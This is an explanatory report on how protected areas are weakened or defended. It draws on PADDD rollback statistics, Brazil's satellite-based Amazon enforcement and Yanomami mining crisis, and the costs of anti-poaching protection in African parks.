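In June, an appeals court revived a suit by Utah and two of its counties against Biden's restoration of national monuments in the state (Winslow, 2026, *Court revives lawsuit challenging decision to expand Utah national monuments*). State leaders have long complained that the monuments are too large and too restrictive.

The dispute is over whether a president can lift a monument's protections alone, as the White House claims, or needs an act of Congress, as the tribes argue. If the White House is right, any later president could also restore them. The tribes have no veto in either case. Three of them helped manage Bears Ears through a commission, which their lawsuit accuses the administration of trying to dismantle, but the commission had no vote on the boundary.

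### Counting rollbacks worldwide

In *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) and its conservation implications*, Mascia and Pailler (2011) searched published research and news reports for legal changes that weakened reserves, and found 89 cases in 27 countries. Their findings challenged conservationists' long-held assumption that parks are permanent. They sorted the cases into downgrades, downsizes and degazettements, the categories PADDDtracker still uses.

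Golden Kroner and colleagues searched much further. They worked through legal archives and consulted experts for the United States and the nine Amazon countries, then added records from 66 other countries, some gathered systematically and others as researchers or members of the public came across them. The table gives their main results for 1892 to 2018.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes enacted | 3,749, affecting 3,048 reserves in 73 countries |
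| Downgrades, downsizes, degazettements | 2,705, 698 and 346 |
| Area removed from protection | 519,857 km² |
| Area placed under looser rules | 1,659,972 km² |
| Tied to industrial extraction and development | 62% of changes with a known cause |
| Tied to local land pressure and claims | 28% of changes with a known cause |
| Later reversed | 24% |
| Made by a legal act that affected several reserves | 89% |

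The last row matters most for interpreting the others, because the database counts one law that loosens the rules in 50 parks as 50 events. Only about 410 of the 3,749 events were changes to one reserve alone, so the number of political decisions was far smaller than the number of events.

Counting rollback events can give a distorted picture, as the American figures show. Of the 269 events, 186 come from a single National Park Service rule of 2016, which lets tribes gather plants for traditional uses if the harvest does no significant ecological harm. Few conservationists would call that a rollback. Only 34 events involved industrial extraction or development. Yet two of the 269 events, the 2017 cuts in Utah, account for 52 percent of all the land removed.

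Leaving out the plant rule strengthens the main global finding. The industrial share of changes with a known cause rises from 62 to 67 percent, and the share tied to local pressure falls from 28 to 24 percent. Infrastructure such as roads and dams accounts for 1,339 of the 1,884 industrial events, more than twice as many as mining, oil, forestry and large-scale farming combined.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Qin and colleagues note that researchers had systematically studied only 13 countries by 2019, so a country may have few recorded events just because its archives are closed. Laws also differ between countries. Bolivia allows companies to extract resources in certain reserves from the day it creates them, so a new oil permit there changes no rule and does not count as a rollback. Bolivia therefore does not necessarily protect its reserves better than Colombia, even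 though rollbacks have affected 5 percent of Bolivia's reserves and 85 percent of Colombia's.

The apparent surge in recent decades is also hard to interpret. Of the events with known dates, 78 percent took place from 2000 onward. (The paper gives this period fewer events than 2008 to 2018, which falls within it, but the percentages are consistent once the two counts are swapped.) But recent laws are easier to find, and there are many more reserves to weaken, with more than 200,000 by 2019 compared with a handful in 1900. PADDDtracker now lists over 4,400 events up to 2020, though some of the increase probably comes from further searching.

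Known legal rollbacks have affected about 1.5 percent of the world's reserves. Where researchers searched systematically, they found much higher shares, including 20 percent of land reserves in Australia and 43 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The global figure is therefore almost certainly an underestimate.

Golden Kroner and colleagues cite evidence that shrinking and abolishing reserves sped up forest loss in Peru and peninsular Malaysia. Forest loss can also lead to these changes, as in Brazil, where reserves that had already lost more forest were more likely to be shrunk or abolished.

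In the tropics, governments are also more likely to roll back large reserves near population centers. Enforced protection tends to save the most forest on land near cities, so the most effective reserves may also be the most likely to lose protection.

### Why persistence pays

Opponents of a reserve can lose many times and try again. Suppose each attempt to open it has the same chance s of success, whatever happened to the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

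1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 2 percent, 115 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Even at 0.5 percent, the chance is 44 percent.

The 115 Arctic drilling proposals may be more realistically counted as one attempt per two-year Congress, since a Congress that has rejected drilling once will probably reject it again the next month. Thirty years contain 15 Congresses, and a 10 percent chance of approval in each gives a 79 percent chance of at least one approval. The refuge's defenders had to win in every Congress because a single loss was enough to allow drilling.

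But a single success is decisive only if its effects last. Governments reversed about a quarter of the recorded rollbacks, and Bears Ears got its old boundary back in less than four years. The greater danger is that somebody does permanent damage before protection returns. Let b be the yearly rate at which governments restore protection to an opened reserve, and d the yearly rate at which lasting damage occurs while it is open. If both rates are constant, the chance that damage comes first is

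d / (b + d)

Suppose restoration takes five years on average, so b is 0.2, and damage takes 20 years, so d is 0.05. Each opening then has a 20 percent chance of causing lasting damage, and a reserve opened five times has a 33 percent chance of avoiding it.

Demand for the land strongly affects this result. With few bidders, as in the Arctic refuge, d is low and a reserve may survive being open for years. If a richer buyer reduced the average wait for damage from 20 years to one, the chance of damage during a single opening would rise from 20 to 83 percent. Restoring protection would probably take longer too, because companies that had invested in the land would fight it. A valid mining claim can outlast the opening, since new protections normally respect existing rights.

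### Making reserves harder to undo

Both 2019 studies recommend that undoing a reserve require approval from the level of government that created it or a higher one. French law already requires approval at the same level under a principle called parallelism, which means that abolishing a reserve takes the same process as creating it.

Equal approval would have prevented few of the rollbacks described here. Congress both created Yosemite National Park and later reduced its size. In Oman, a royal decree created a sanctuary for the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in 1994, and another decree shrank it by 90 percent in 2007, after poachers had devastated the herd. The land removed overlapped with oil and gas concessions. For American monuments, equal approval would let a president acting alone undo any monument that a president had created alone, which is close to the power the White House already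 claims. The rule helps mainly when a ministry or agency tries to loosen protections that a legislature enacted.

Requiring more consents to remove a reserve's protection than it took to create the reserve should, in theory, work better. If each of the 15 attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, adding a second body that independently approves one attempt in ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 79 to 14 percent. But the two bodies' decisions are often linked. In 2017 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, so three consents were not much harder to get than one. Qin and colleagues say only that such mechanisms "may reduce" rollbacks, and the research they cite concerns conservation agreements on private land.

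Golden Kroner and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers debate rollbacks separately from other policies. This would have mattered in the Arctic, where Congress approved drilling as part of a tax law. A separate bill would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate. But one Congress cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute, so the same tax law could have suspended a rule requiring a separate vote. A lasting rule would need to be in the constitution.

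In 2014, the oil company SOCO stopped exploring in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, under pressure from campaigners and UNESCO, the UN agency that oversees World Heritage Sites. But the pressure did not change what the government wanted, and a year later the Congolese parliament passed a law that made oil exploration possible in every reserve in the country.

Strong safeguards can also block useful changes. A rule that made every loosening difficult would obstruct mines, but also the return of land to displaced residents and changes like the plant-gathering rule. It would preserve boundaries that officials drew badly or without consulting residents, and governments might create fewer reserves if they could never correct such mistakes. Qin and colleagues suggest banning rollbacks only for particular purposes, such as fossil fuel extraction, or in particular places,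 such as World Heritage Sites. This would target the changes most likely to do permanent harm and still allow others.

### Abandonment without repeal

Even if repeal becomes harder, a government can still neglect a reserve it no longer wants. In *Conservation abandonment is a policy blind spot*, Pienkowski, Clark and colleagues (2025) define conservation abandonment to include both the formal reversal of rules and boundaries and managers' quiet failure to do their job. Paper parks are an example of the second.

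The University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* says that abandoned projects often stay in official progress reports. It notes that 28 percent of British land counts as protected, while a coalition of wildlife groups estimates that less than 6 percent is effectively managed for nature. Not all of that gap is abandonment, since some of the land may never have been managed for wildlife. Pienkowski and colleagues mainly argue for better monitoring. Except for protected areas, there is almost no data on how often conservation projects lapse.

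Two examples suggest why some conservation efforts last. In *Does Conservation Last*, Pienkowski recalls visiting forests in Uganda where agreements with local communities were still in force on paper, but many residents had never heard of them or thought they had ended. In Belize, by contrast, a project that helps farmers grow cacao under forest trees was still running after nearly 15 years, partly because the farmers earned money from it. Two cases are weak evidence, however. Pienkowski also points out that ending a project can be right if it has failed, harmed people or outlived its purpose.

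Neglect can also make repeal easier. Oman cited poaching when it shrank the oryx sanctuary. The July 2026 proclamation on Grand Staircase-Escalante argues that the Bureau of Land Management has tighter budgets than in 2017 and that the old monument is too large for it to care for properly. A government that controls both the budget and the boundary can underfund a reserve and then cite poor management as a reason to shrink it. Protecting only the boundary would still allow this.

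## The Brazilian Amazon: strong central enforcement, withdrawn and restored

Brazil has twice cut forest clearing in the Amazon by more than 70 percent, first between 2004 and 2012 and again since 2022. The federal government achieved much of each reduction by finding and punishing illegal clearing. Between the two periods, it let that enforcement weaken, and yearly clearing almost tripled. A central government can therefore protect a large forest quickly, but that protection can also lapse quickly.

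Just over half of the Brazilian Amazon is reserve or Indigenous land, where the law forbids or tightly restricts clearing. Farmers elsewhere in the region may clear at most 20 percent of their property. Federal officials have told researchers informally that more than 90 percent of clearing is illegal, so total clearing in the region is a rough measure of how well the government enforces the law.

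### The official record

Brazil's space agency, INPE, has measured clearing from satellite images since 1988. Each of its years runs from August to July.

| Year | Forest cleared (km²) | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | Government launches its action plan against clearing |
| 2008 | 12,911 | Credit limits and the first list of priority municipalities |
| 2012 | 4,571 | Congress loosens the Forest Code |
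| 2018 | 7,536 | Last full year before Jair Bolsonaro's presidency |
| 2021 | 13,038 | Action plan shelved |
| 2022 | 11,594 | Action plan still shelved |
| 2023 | 9,064 | President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revives the plan in January |
| 2024 | 6,518 | Plan in force |
| 2025 | 5,796 (estimate) | Plan in force |
| 2026 | 3,335 (estimate) | Plan in force |

The 2004 total was the second highest on record, after 1995, according to the science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2020). INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) gives the newest figure, 3,335 square kilometers, which is the lowest since measurement began. It may change a little when the agency finishes processing its images. INPE revised its 2021 estimate, for example, from 13,235 square kilometers to 13,038.

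The government published this record low nine days before a presidential runoff, so an outside check is useful. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, has its own monitoring system. Its *Sistema de Alerta de Desmatamento* (2026) shows clearing down 28 percent in the 11 months to June 2026, a smaller fall than INPE's.

INPE's yearly deforestation rate counts only patches larger than 6.25 hectares that have lost all their original forest. It leaves out forest that fire, drought or selective logging has damaged but not destroyed. Such damage affects about 40 percent of the Amazon, according to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). This damage does not seem to have replaced clearing in the past year, since Imazon's count of newly degraded forest fell from about 35,000 square kilometers to 2,500. But much of that drop followed an exceptionally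 bad fire season in 2024, and the next drought could reverse it.

Clearing grew by 65 percent between 2012 and 2018, under two presidents, and then by 73 percent between 2018 and 2021. Many accounts blame the rise on Bolsonaro, but it began before he took office in January 2019. *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Ritchie, 2026) describes the rates under the two earlier presidents as relatively stable, which is fair only by comparison with the periods before and after.

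### From satellite alert to raid

Until 2004 the federal environmental agency, IBAMA, found illegal clearing mostly through intelligence work and a telephone hotline. Its inspectors often arrived after the crew had gone. The action plan gave them DETER, a system in which INPE compares recent satellite images of the same place and sends IBAMA the coordinates of any new gap in the forest. The first version used images with a resolution of 250 meters. INPE sent alert maps every two weeks at first and every weekday from 2011.

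Speed matters because inspectors must catch people in the act to impose the heaviest penalties. They can fine a landowner months later, but they can seize or destroy a bulldozer only while it is still on the site. They can also embargo the cleared land, which bars the owner from farming it.

Clearing is profitable when π > p × (qF + C). In the earlier example, clearing earned $400 a hectare, and a $5,000 fine cost offenders only $15 on average because the state collected so few fines. If inspectors arrive after the crew has left and can impose only the fine, clearing is profitable even if they catch every offender. If they arrive in time to destroy a $100,000 bulldozer that was clearing 50 hectares, the loss adds $2,000 a hectare to the cost of being caught, and a 20 percent chance of being caught is enough to make clearing unprofitable.

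Since 2008, federal rules have also required farmers in the Amazon to show that they comply with environmental law before getting subsidized farm loans. These rules affect even farmers whom inspectors never visit. The revived plan proposes going further by barring bank loans to any property with illegal clearing.

In 2008, the government also began publishing a list of priority municipalities, the local government areas with the worst clearing. The first list had 36 municipalities. Inspectors concentrated on these places, and landowners there found it harder to get permits and credit. To get off the list, a municipality had to bring yearly clearing below 40 square kilometers and have at least 80 percent of its private land in an official register. Paragominas, in the state of Pará, was the first to do so, in 2010.

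In Indonesia, a district that let loggers in kept the money while others bore much of the damage. Brazil's list penalized a whole municipality for clearing within its borders, which gave mayors and law-abiding farmers a reason to pressure their neighbors. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) reports that 81 municipalities were on the list at the end of 2024. The government now also offers rewards, including extra money for listed municipalities that reduce their forest losses.

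Under Bolsonaro, satellites still detected forest clearing, but much of the punishment stopped. In April 2019 the president publicly disowned the burning of loggers' machinery by IBAMA's inspectors. That August the government dismissed the head of INPE, who had defended the agency's figures showing that clearing was rising. According to ABC News, the government also halted sanctions based on satellite detection, which many regard as the most effective tool against clearing. *Governo Bolsonaro consolida projeto de destruição da Amazônia*, by the Brazilian environmental and Indigenous rights group Instituto Socioambiental, accuses Bolsonaro of deliberately running down IBAMA. It also notes that clearing rose in 2021 for the fourth year in a row, the first such run on record.

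### What clouds reveal about enforcement

The raids' effect on clearing is hard to measure because IBAMA sends inspectors where clearing is worst. Places with many fines therefore tend to have a lot of clearing, even if every fine prevents some. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) found that a direct comparison of fines and clearing gives an estimated effect of almost exactly zero.

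Cloud cover made it possible to estimate how inspections affected deforestation. DETER's satellite could not detect clearing under clouds, so a municipality with a cloudy year got fewer alerts and fewer inspections, regardless of how much forest people were clearing. If clearing rose the following year, the drop in inspections was probably the cause.

Assunção and colleagues followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, using the number of fines to measure IBAMA's presence. When clouds covered an additional 10 percent of a municipality, fines fell by 5.6 percent. As a check, they tested whether next year's clouds predicted this year's fines and found no clear relationship. They adjusted for temperature, farm prices and rain, which might itself discourage clearing. They measured clearing with a separate, higher-resolution set of images and accounted for clouds in those too.

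By one estimate, 50 percent more enforcement would reduce clearing the next year by about 25 percent. The average municipality had about ten fines and lost 13 square kilometers of forest a year, so five more fines would save a little over three square kilometers.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The standard error implies a range from about 2 to 50 percent, and even that may be too narrow, because clouds affected fines only modestly, barely enough to pass the usual test for this method. An average effect across the region is consistent with Börner and colleagues' finding that inspections clearly worked in only some states.

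Assunção and colleagues also simulated a decade in which the government never adopted the satellite system and kept issuing fines at the 2002 to 2004 rate. About 279,000 square kilometers of forest would have disappeared, compared with roughly 70,000 in reality. With no enforcement, the loss would have been 338,000.

The second scenario is hard to believe. It implies more than 30,000 square kilometers of deforestation a year for a decade, more than in the worst year on record, and it assumes that a relationship measured from small changes in enforcement still holds when enforcement vanishes. The first scenario implies a rate close to that of 2004, which is at least plausible if demand for land had stayed as high. An earlier estimate from the same research group, in Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon*, is equivalent to about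 12,000 square kilometers saved per year over five years, compared with about 21,000 in the first scenario. Even the lower figure would make the satellite system one of the most successful conservation measures ever.

The effort was cheap for its scale. IBAMA and INPE together spent $6.85 billion over the period, or at most about $150 a year per square kilometer of the Brazilian Amazon, and much of that paid for other work. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found no evidence that enforcement pushed clearing into neighboring municipalities or reduced farm output. Clearing might still have moved farther away, but a large shift to the Cerrado, the savanna region south and east of the Amazon, is unlikely because it also had its lowest recorded clearing in 2026, as Ritchie points out.

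The 2019 version also estimated that halving enforcement would increase clearing by 44 percent. It noted that the government's original 2020 budget proposed cutting support for monitoring and enforcement by up to half.

### At Brazil's border

The cloud study measures the effect of having more or fewer inspectors, but a national government also affects clearing through roads, land titles, farm credit and the signals its leaders send. Burgess, Costa and Olken (2019), in *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune*, measured the combined effect by comparing forest just inside Brazil with forest just across its Amazon borders. Along most of the border, soil, rain and distance from major markets change gradually from one side to the other, so a sudden jump in clearing at the border probably comes from something Brazil does differently.

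In 2000, land on the Brazilian side of the border was 37 percent more likely to have lost its forest than land on the other side. From 2001 to 2005, yearly clearing on the Brazilian side was more than three times the rate on the other side. The difference disappeared in 2006, soon after the action plan began. It returned from 2014, and Brazilian clearing rose to nearly its earlier level.

This helps rule out the main rival explanation for Brazil's first success, which is that world prices for beef and soybeans fell in the mid-2000s and made clearing less profitable everywhere. Lower prices should have reduced clearing on both sides of the border, so they would not easily explain why the gap closed. They may still account for part of the fall in Brazil's total.

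The comparison has two weaknesses. Most clearing happens far from the border, along the southern and eastern edges of the forest, where enforcement may work differently. Changes in the neighboring countries can also open or close a gap, although several of them would be unlikely to change policy by coincidence whenever Brazil did.

The border results are evidence both for and against central power, because a capable government can open land as efficiently as it can protect it. Before 2006 Brazil had a more capable state than most of its Amazon neighbors, but it lost forest faster. For decades its government had built roads into the forest and encouraged people to settle there.

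The second reversal came in 2014, when Dilma Rousseff was president. She was from the same party as Lula, who had launched the action plan. Burgess, Costa and Olken link the renewed clearing to an economic crisis and a weakening commitment to environmental rules. Central protection can therefore weaken without a change of ruling party.

### Rondônia

Brazil's states create and manage their own reserves alongside the federal ones. In Rondônia, a heavily cleared state on the Bolivian border, politicians have repeatedly tried to give land in state reserves to ranchers and settlers.

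State governments have also used their powers to bargain over federal land. In 2009 the federal government wanted to build the Jirau dam, whose reservoir would flood part of a state reserve. Thousands of settlers had moved into Bom Futuro, a federal forest reserve in Rondônia. The state agreed to let the dam proceed, and in return the federal government agreed to give up much of Bom Futuro. In 2010 Congress cut the reserve from about 2,800 square kilometers to 970.

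Tesfaw, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Land-use and land-cover change shape the sustainability and impacts of protected areas*, studied Rondônia's reserves as the outcome of bargains like this one. They argue that a reserve is easiest to give away when it has already failed, because conservationists then have less to defend and settlers more to gain. Consistent with this, reserves that had lost forest about as fast as the land around them were more likely to lose their legal status, and abolishing those reserves caused little or no extra clearing.

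Worldwide, by contrast, the reserves that save the most forest seem to face the most pressure for repeal. Both patterns can hold, because demand for land may determine which reserves face that pressure, while the condition of the forest determines which of them survive it. If so, enforcement raids protect a reserve's legal status as well as its trees. But Tesfaw and colleagues examined only a small number of reserves in one state, so the finding needs testing elsewhere.

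Their result also implies that people who want a reserve abolished have a reason to invade it first. Jaci-Paraná, a state reserve meant for rubber tappers and other forest users, filled with illegal cattle ranches. In May 2021 Rondônia passed a law that removed protection from almost 90 percent of it and from part of Guajará-Mirim State Park, about 2,200 square kilometers in total.

Brazil's constitution makes reserves harder to undo than to create. A president or governor can establish one by decree, but only a legislature can shrink it. The need for legislative approval did not prevent the cuts in Rondônia, because the assembly and the governor both supported them. The state's highest court struck down the cuts that November. In 2025 the assembly overrode the governor's veto to pass an amnesty for ranchers in Jaci-Paraná.

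Federal enforcement still seems to have made a large difference. Rondônia lost 1,673 square kilometers of forest in 2021 and an estimated 239 in 2025, a fall of 86 percent, compared with 56 percent across the whole Amazon. The same governor, a Bolsonaro ally, held office in both years, so a change in state leadership can't explain Rondônia's decline. NovoEste's *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026) reports that satellite alerts in the state fell by another 41 percent the following year. Some of the decline may have happened because ranchers had already cleared much of the forest that was easy to reach. But clearing did fall under a hostile state government.

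Federal policy has had uneven results across the Amazon states. In 2025 clearing fell in eight of the nine states but rose by 25 percent in Mato Grosso, the center of Brazil's soybean industry. A year later deforestation alerts in Mato Grosso fell by almost half, while those in Roraima, in the far north, rose by a third.

### Gold in Yanomami territory

The Yanomami are an Indigenous people who live in the forest along Brazil's border with Venezuela. Their territory in Brazil covers about 96,000 square kilometers, which is larger than Portugal. About 30,000 people live there, mostly by hunting, fishing and gardening. The territory is probably Brazil's clearest example of land kept for people whose economy produces far less money than outsiders could make there.

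Gold miners first invaded the Yanomami territory in large numbers in the late 1980s, when up to 40,000 arrived and diseases such as malaria killed many residents. The federal government expelled most of the miners and gave the territory full legal recognition in 1992. The federal government owns the land and nobody may sell it, but the constitution reserves its use for the Yanomami. Informal gold mining on Indigenous land is illegal.

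A second invasion grew rapidly after 2018. By 2022 there were an estimated 20,000 miners, or two for every three residents. They came by river and by air from hidden airstrips, with fuel, dredges and satellite internet. Using satellite images, Hutukara, the main Yanomami association, found that the area scarred by mining had roughly quadrupled between October 2018 and December 2022, to 5,053 hectares.

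That was only about 0.05 percent of the territory, so by the usual measure of a forest reserve it remained almost intact. But the miners had muddied the rivers and poisoned them with mercury, scared off game, and left pits of standing water where malarial mosquitoes bred. They took over airstrips that medical teams depended on, and armed men made some health posts too dangerous to staff. The news site Sumaúma reported that 570 young children had died of preventable causes in four years.

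Yanomami leaders documented the invasion and took their case to the Supreme Court, which in 2021 ordered the government to protect them. The government ran some short operations, but the miners returned and their numbers kept growing. The Yanomami had legal title, evidence and a court order, but only the federal executive had the aircraft and armed officers to protect them.

In January 2023, three weeks after Lula took office, the health ministry declared an emergency. The air force restricted flights over the territory, and IBAMA agents destroyed aircraft and dredges and blocked supply boats. Thousands of miners left within weeks.

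Some miners came back later that year as military support declined. Hutukara found that the scarred area grew by 54 percent in 2022 and by another 7 percent in 2023, to 5,432 hectares. In early 2024 the government opened a permanent office in Boa Vista, the nearest large city, to coordinate the agencies involved. By late 2025 it reported that the area of active mining had fallen by more than 90 percent since the office opened.

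The government was judging its own operation, but the result is more impressive given that gold rose from about $1,300 an ounce in 2018 to more than $4,000 in October 2025. Mining should have expanded unless the risks to miners had grown even faster. Some mining probably moved elsewhere. Greenpeace reported in 2025 that it had surged in Sararé, an Indigenous territory in Mato Grosso that had received less attention.

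The health crisis took longer to ease. Officials recorded 343 deaths in 2022 and 363 in 2023, though they said earlier counts had missed many deaths because health workers could not reach some villages. In the first half of 2024 they recorded 155, down from 213 in the same months of 2023. Removing miners takes weeks, but rebuilding clinics and restoring food supplies takes years, and mercury stays in rivers and fish for even longer. A lapse in protection that a forest could survive may permanently harm a group of people.

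### Whether legal title protects the forest

Miners overran Yanomami land even though it had the strongest legal status available, so title does not guarantee protection. It may still help on average.

Brazil recognizes an Indigenous territory in stages. The federal Indigenous agency studies the claim and proposes a boundary, the justice minister declares the land Indigenous, surveyors mark it out, and the president signs a decree known as homologation. Only this decree gives residents what *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath and Bayi, 2020) calls full property rights. These rights give them a much stronger legal basis for expelling outsiders and demanding help from federal police.

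Baragwanath and Bayi used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside each territory's boundary with forest just outside it. They found no effect in territories that had not been homologated by the president's signature. In homologated territories, clearing was significantly lower inside the boundary, by about two-thirds on their main estimate.

One objection is leakage. If title pushes ranchers just across the boundary, the comparison will overstate how much forest it saves.

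The date of homologation may not be random either, although Baragwanath and Bayi argue that the long bureaucratic process makes it unrelated to pressure on the forest. Presidents choose when to sign, and they may sign first where few farmers object, or when they are also sending more inspectors. The cause could then be political support for a territory, of which title is only one part.

In *Indigenous land rights and deforestation*, BenYishay, Heuser and colleagues (2017) compared communities that gained formal rights at different times and found no effect on deforestation. Many of those communities were remote and already faced little clearing. Baragwanath and Bayi looked only at boundaries, where pressure from outside is greatest. Formal rights may therefore reduce clearing mainly near a territory's edge and have little effect deep inside it.

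Recent trends are consistent with the idea that clearing on Indigenous lands starts low and responds less to changes in enforcement. IPAM (2025), a Brazilian research institute, reports that between 2022 and 2024 clearing fell by 72 percent in conservation reserves, 36 percent on rural properties and only 26 percent on Indigenous lands. Indigenous lands cover more than a fifth of the Amazon, but Imazon reports that they had just 1 percent of its clearing in June 2026. Some of them are hard to reach, so legal title is not the only reason they have so little clearing.

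If final approval helps protect Indigenous territories, delaying it does harm. Bolsonaro had promised not to recognize another centimeter of Indigenous land, and he approved no territories in his four years as president. Lula resumed approvals in April 2023.

Farm groups and their allies in Congress want a permanent rule that Indigenous peoples can claim only land they occupied, or were already contesting, on October 5, 1988, when Brazil's constitution took effect. Supporters say farmers who bought land in good faith need to know it is safe from new claims. Opponents reply that many communities were absent from their land in 1988 because settlers or the state had driven them out, so the rule would reward the expulsions.

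The Supreme Court rejected the cutoff in September 2023. Congress then passed a bill to establish it, Lula vetoed the bill's main parts, and Congress overrode the veto that December. Two years later the court ruled against the cutoff again, and in the same month the Senate approved a constitutional amendment to restore it. The amendment still needed the lower house's approval.

The Yanomami's boundary, settled in 1992, shows why both sides care so much about final recognition. It stayed the same during the four-year term of a president who wanted to open Indigenous land to mining. Because the legal claim had survived, officials in the next government had to remove the miners but did not have to win back the land in court or in Congress.

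### One election for the whole forest

The Amazon lost more than 45,000 square kilometers of forest from 2019 to 2022 and about 25,000 in the next four years. The difference, almost the area of Slovenia, roughly indicates how much forest loss can depend on who controls the federal government, although prices and weather also changed.

That control nearly changed hands again in October 2026. Lula won the runoff with 51.79 percent of the vote to 48.21 percent for Bolsonaro's son Flávio, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Lula would have lost if two in every hundred voters had switched from him to Flávio. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Flávio asked for the election to be annulled. A new president might have kept parts of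 the action plan, since record farm exports have weakened the claim that protection holds back the economy. But inspection across the whole region would have depended on that president's decision.

Dividing control among the nine Amazon states would spread the risk. Suppose any government has a 30 percent chance of being hostile to forest protection. With one government in charge, the whole forest has a 30 percent chance of losing protection. With nine independent states, that chance falls to about 1 in 50,000, but the chance that at least one state removes protection from its forest is 96 percent. The expected share of forest without protection is 30 percent in both cases.

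The better arrangement depends on the kind of damage. Nine governments may do worse than one if ranchers and miners can easily move to the most permissive state, as the Indonesian model implies. But relying on one government is dangerous if a single period without protection would be disastrous, as it nearly was for the Yanomami. Real states are also not independent, because one election can shift many of them in the same political direction.

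A third option is to give each level of government the power to stop clearing without the other's help. If the federal government and a state each had an independent 30 percent chance of being hostile, both would be hostile at once only 9 percent of the time. Brazil has part of this arrangement, since IBAMA can raid illegal ranches in a state reserve even if the governor objects. It is harder for states to fill in for IBAMA, because few Amazon states have enough inspectors, and those with the most clearing often have governors who sympathize with the ranchers.

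Courts can try to make enforcement less dependent on elections. In March 2024 the Supreme Court ordered the federal government to keep carrying out the action plan, so a future president who abandoned the plan would at least be breaking a court order. But the court had also ordered protection for the Yanomami in 2021, and most of the miners stayed until a new president sent in the aircraft.

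## African parks: what enforcement costs and who can supply it

Brazil could pay for its own raids. Protecting the Amazon cost it at most about $150 per square kilometer a year, partly because satellites did much of the searching. Many African governments have less money and a harder task, since satellites can detect cleared fields but not poachers on foot. Twelve of these governments have handed entire parks to African Parks, a nonprofit based in South Africa that raises money from donors and runs the ranger force. Researchers estimate that it reduced elephant poaching by about a third. But its parks depend on donors and the host government's goodwill, and people living nearby have little power over the guards.

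### Rhinos and elephants in the Luangwa Valley

In the early 1970s the Luangwa Valley, in northeastern Zambia, had about 100,000 elephants and at least 4,000 black rhinos. By the mid-1980s about 25,000 elephants and 100 rhinos remained. A fall in copper prices had damaged Zambia's economy, and law enforcement in the parks began to collapse just as ivory and rhino horn prices soared, which made poaching more profitable and less risky.

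The Save the Rhino Trust began sending out foot patrols in late 1979 and had spent about $1 million by 1985. In *Black rhinos and African elephants*, Leader-Williams (1990) drew on a 1988 study with Albon to examine what the money had achieved. The patrols recorded how often they saw rhinos and elephants in six areas, and a more accurate count of rhinos in one area confirmed that the sightings were a reliable guide. Between 1979 and 1985, 337 patrols covered the 400 square kilometers at the core of South Luangwa National Park, while only 30 visited the 4,636 square kilometers of North Luangwa, so the core had about 130 times as many patrols per square kilometer.

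Rhino sightings fell by 63 percent a year across the valley, and by between 24 and 99 percent in individual areas. Elephant sightings fell by 12 percent a year overall, though they rose in some places. Both species did better where patrols were denser, after adjusting for the size of each area and the number of animals seen there at the start. But rhinos kept disappearing even in the core, where one or two patrols were on duty at all times from 1982. Leader-Williams estimated that stopping the losses there would have taken five patrols, or one for every 80 square kilometers. At that density, the valley's four national parks would have needed about 208 permanent patrols, but the trust had only enough people for the core.

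To find what adequate protection would cost, Leader-Williams and Albon compared African governments' spending on conservation areas in 1980 with later changes in their countries' rhino and elephant numbers. On average, rhino numbers held steady where spending reached $230 per square kilometer a year, and elephant numbers where it reached $215. Luangwa had about $21, with $11 from the government and $10 from donors. If the trust had concentrated all of its donated money on 725 square kilometers, it could have spent $250 per square kilometer and protected land that would normally hold almost 300 rhinos.

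The evidence that money and patrols slowed the losses is stronger than the evidence for any exact threshold. Six areas make a small sample, and patrols in one may have driven poachers into the next. Elephants also move to places where they feel safe, so well-guarded areas looked more successful than they were. In the comparison between countries, governments that spent more on parks may also have been less corrupt. Leader-Williams warned against treating $230 as a fixed figure, because it was based on two valuable species on one continent in one year. By 1990 he thought the cost was probably closer to $400, because of inflation and the greater rewards for poaching. That was still far less than the roughly $22,000 a year it would have cost, at London Zoo's prices, to keep the rhinos and elephants from an average square kilometer of the valley.

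### What parks need and what they get

For *More than $1 billion needed annually to secure Africa's protected areas*, Lindsey, Miller and colleagues (2018) collected the 2015 budgets of 282 state-owned reserves with lions. They used lions as a sign of a park's general health and estimated the minimum cost of protecting them in three ways. Some of the researchers explain these methods in The Conversation's *How we arrived at a $1 billion annual price tag*. The table compares their figures with the earlier ones, without adjusting for inflation.

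| Measure | US$ per km² per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending, Luangwa Valley, 1979–85 | 21 | Leader-Williams |
| Spending at which elephant numbers held steady, 1980 | 215 | Leader-Williams |
| Spending at which rhino numbers held steady, 1980 | 230 | Leader-Williams |
| Actual budget of the median lion reserve, 2015 | 200 | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Need, judging by budgets at reserves run by African Parks | 978 | The Conversation |
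| Need, from a model of keeping lions at half the number the land can support | 1,271 | The Conversation |
| Need, from the cost of managing lions in unfenced reserves | 2,030 | The Conversation |

In 2015 money, $230 from 1980 would be about $660, so the median lion reserve had less than a third of what Leader-Williams and Albon thought necessary. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that 88 to 94 percent of the reserves had too little money, and that those reserves had on average 10 to 20 percent of what they needed.

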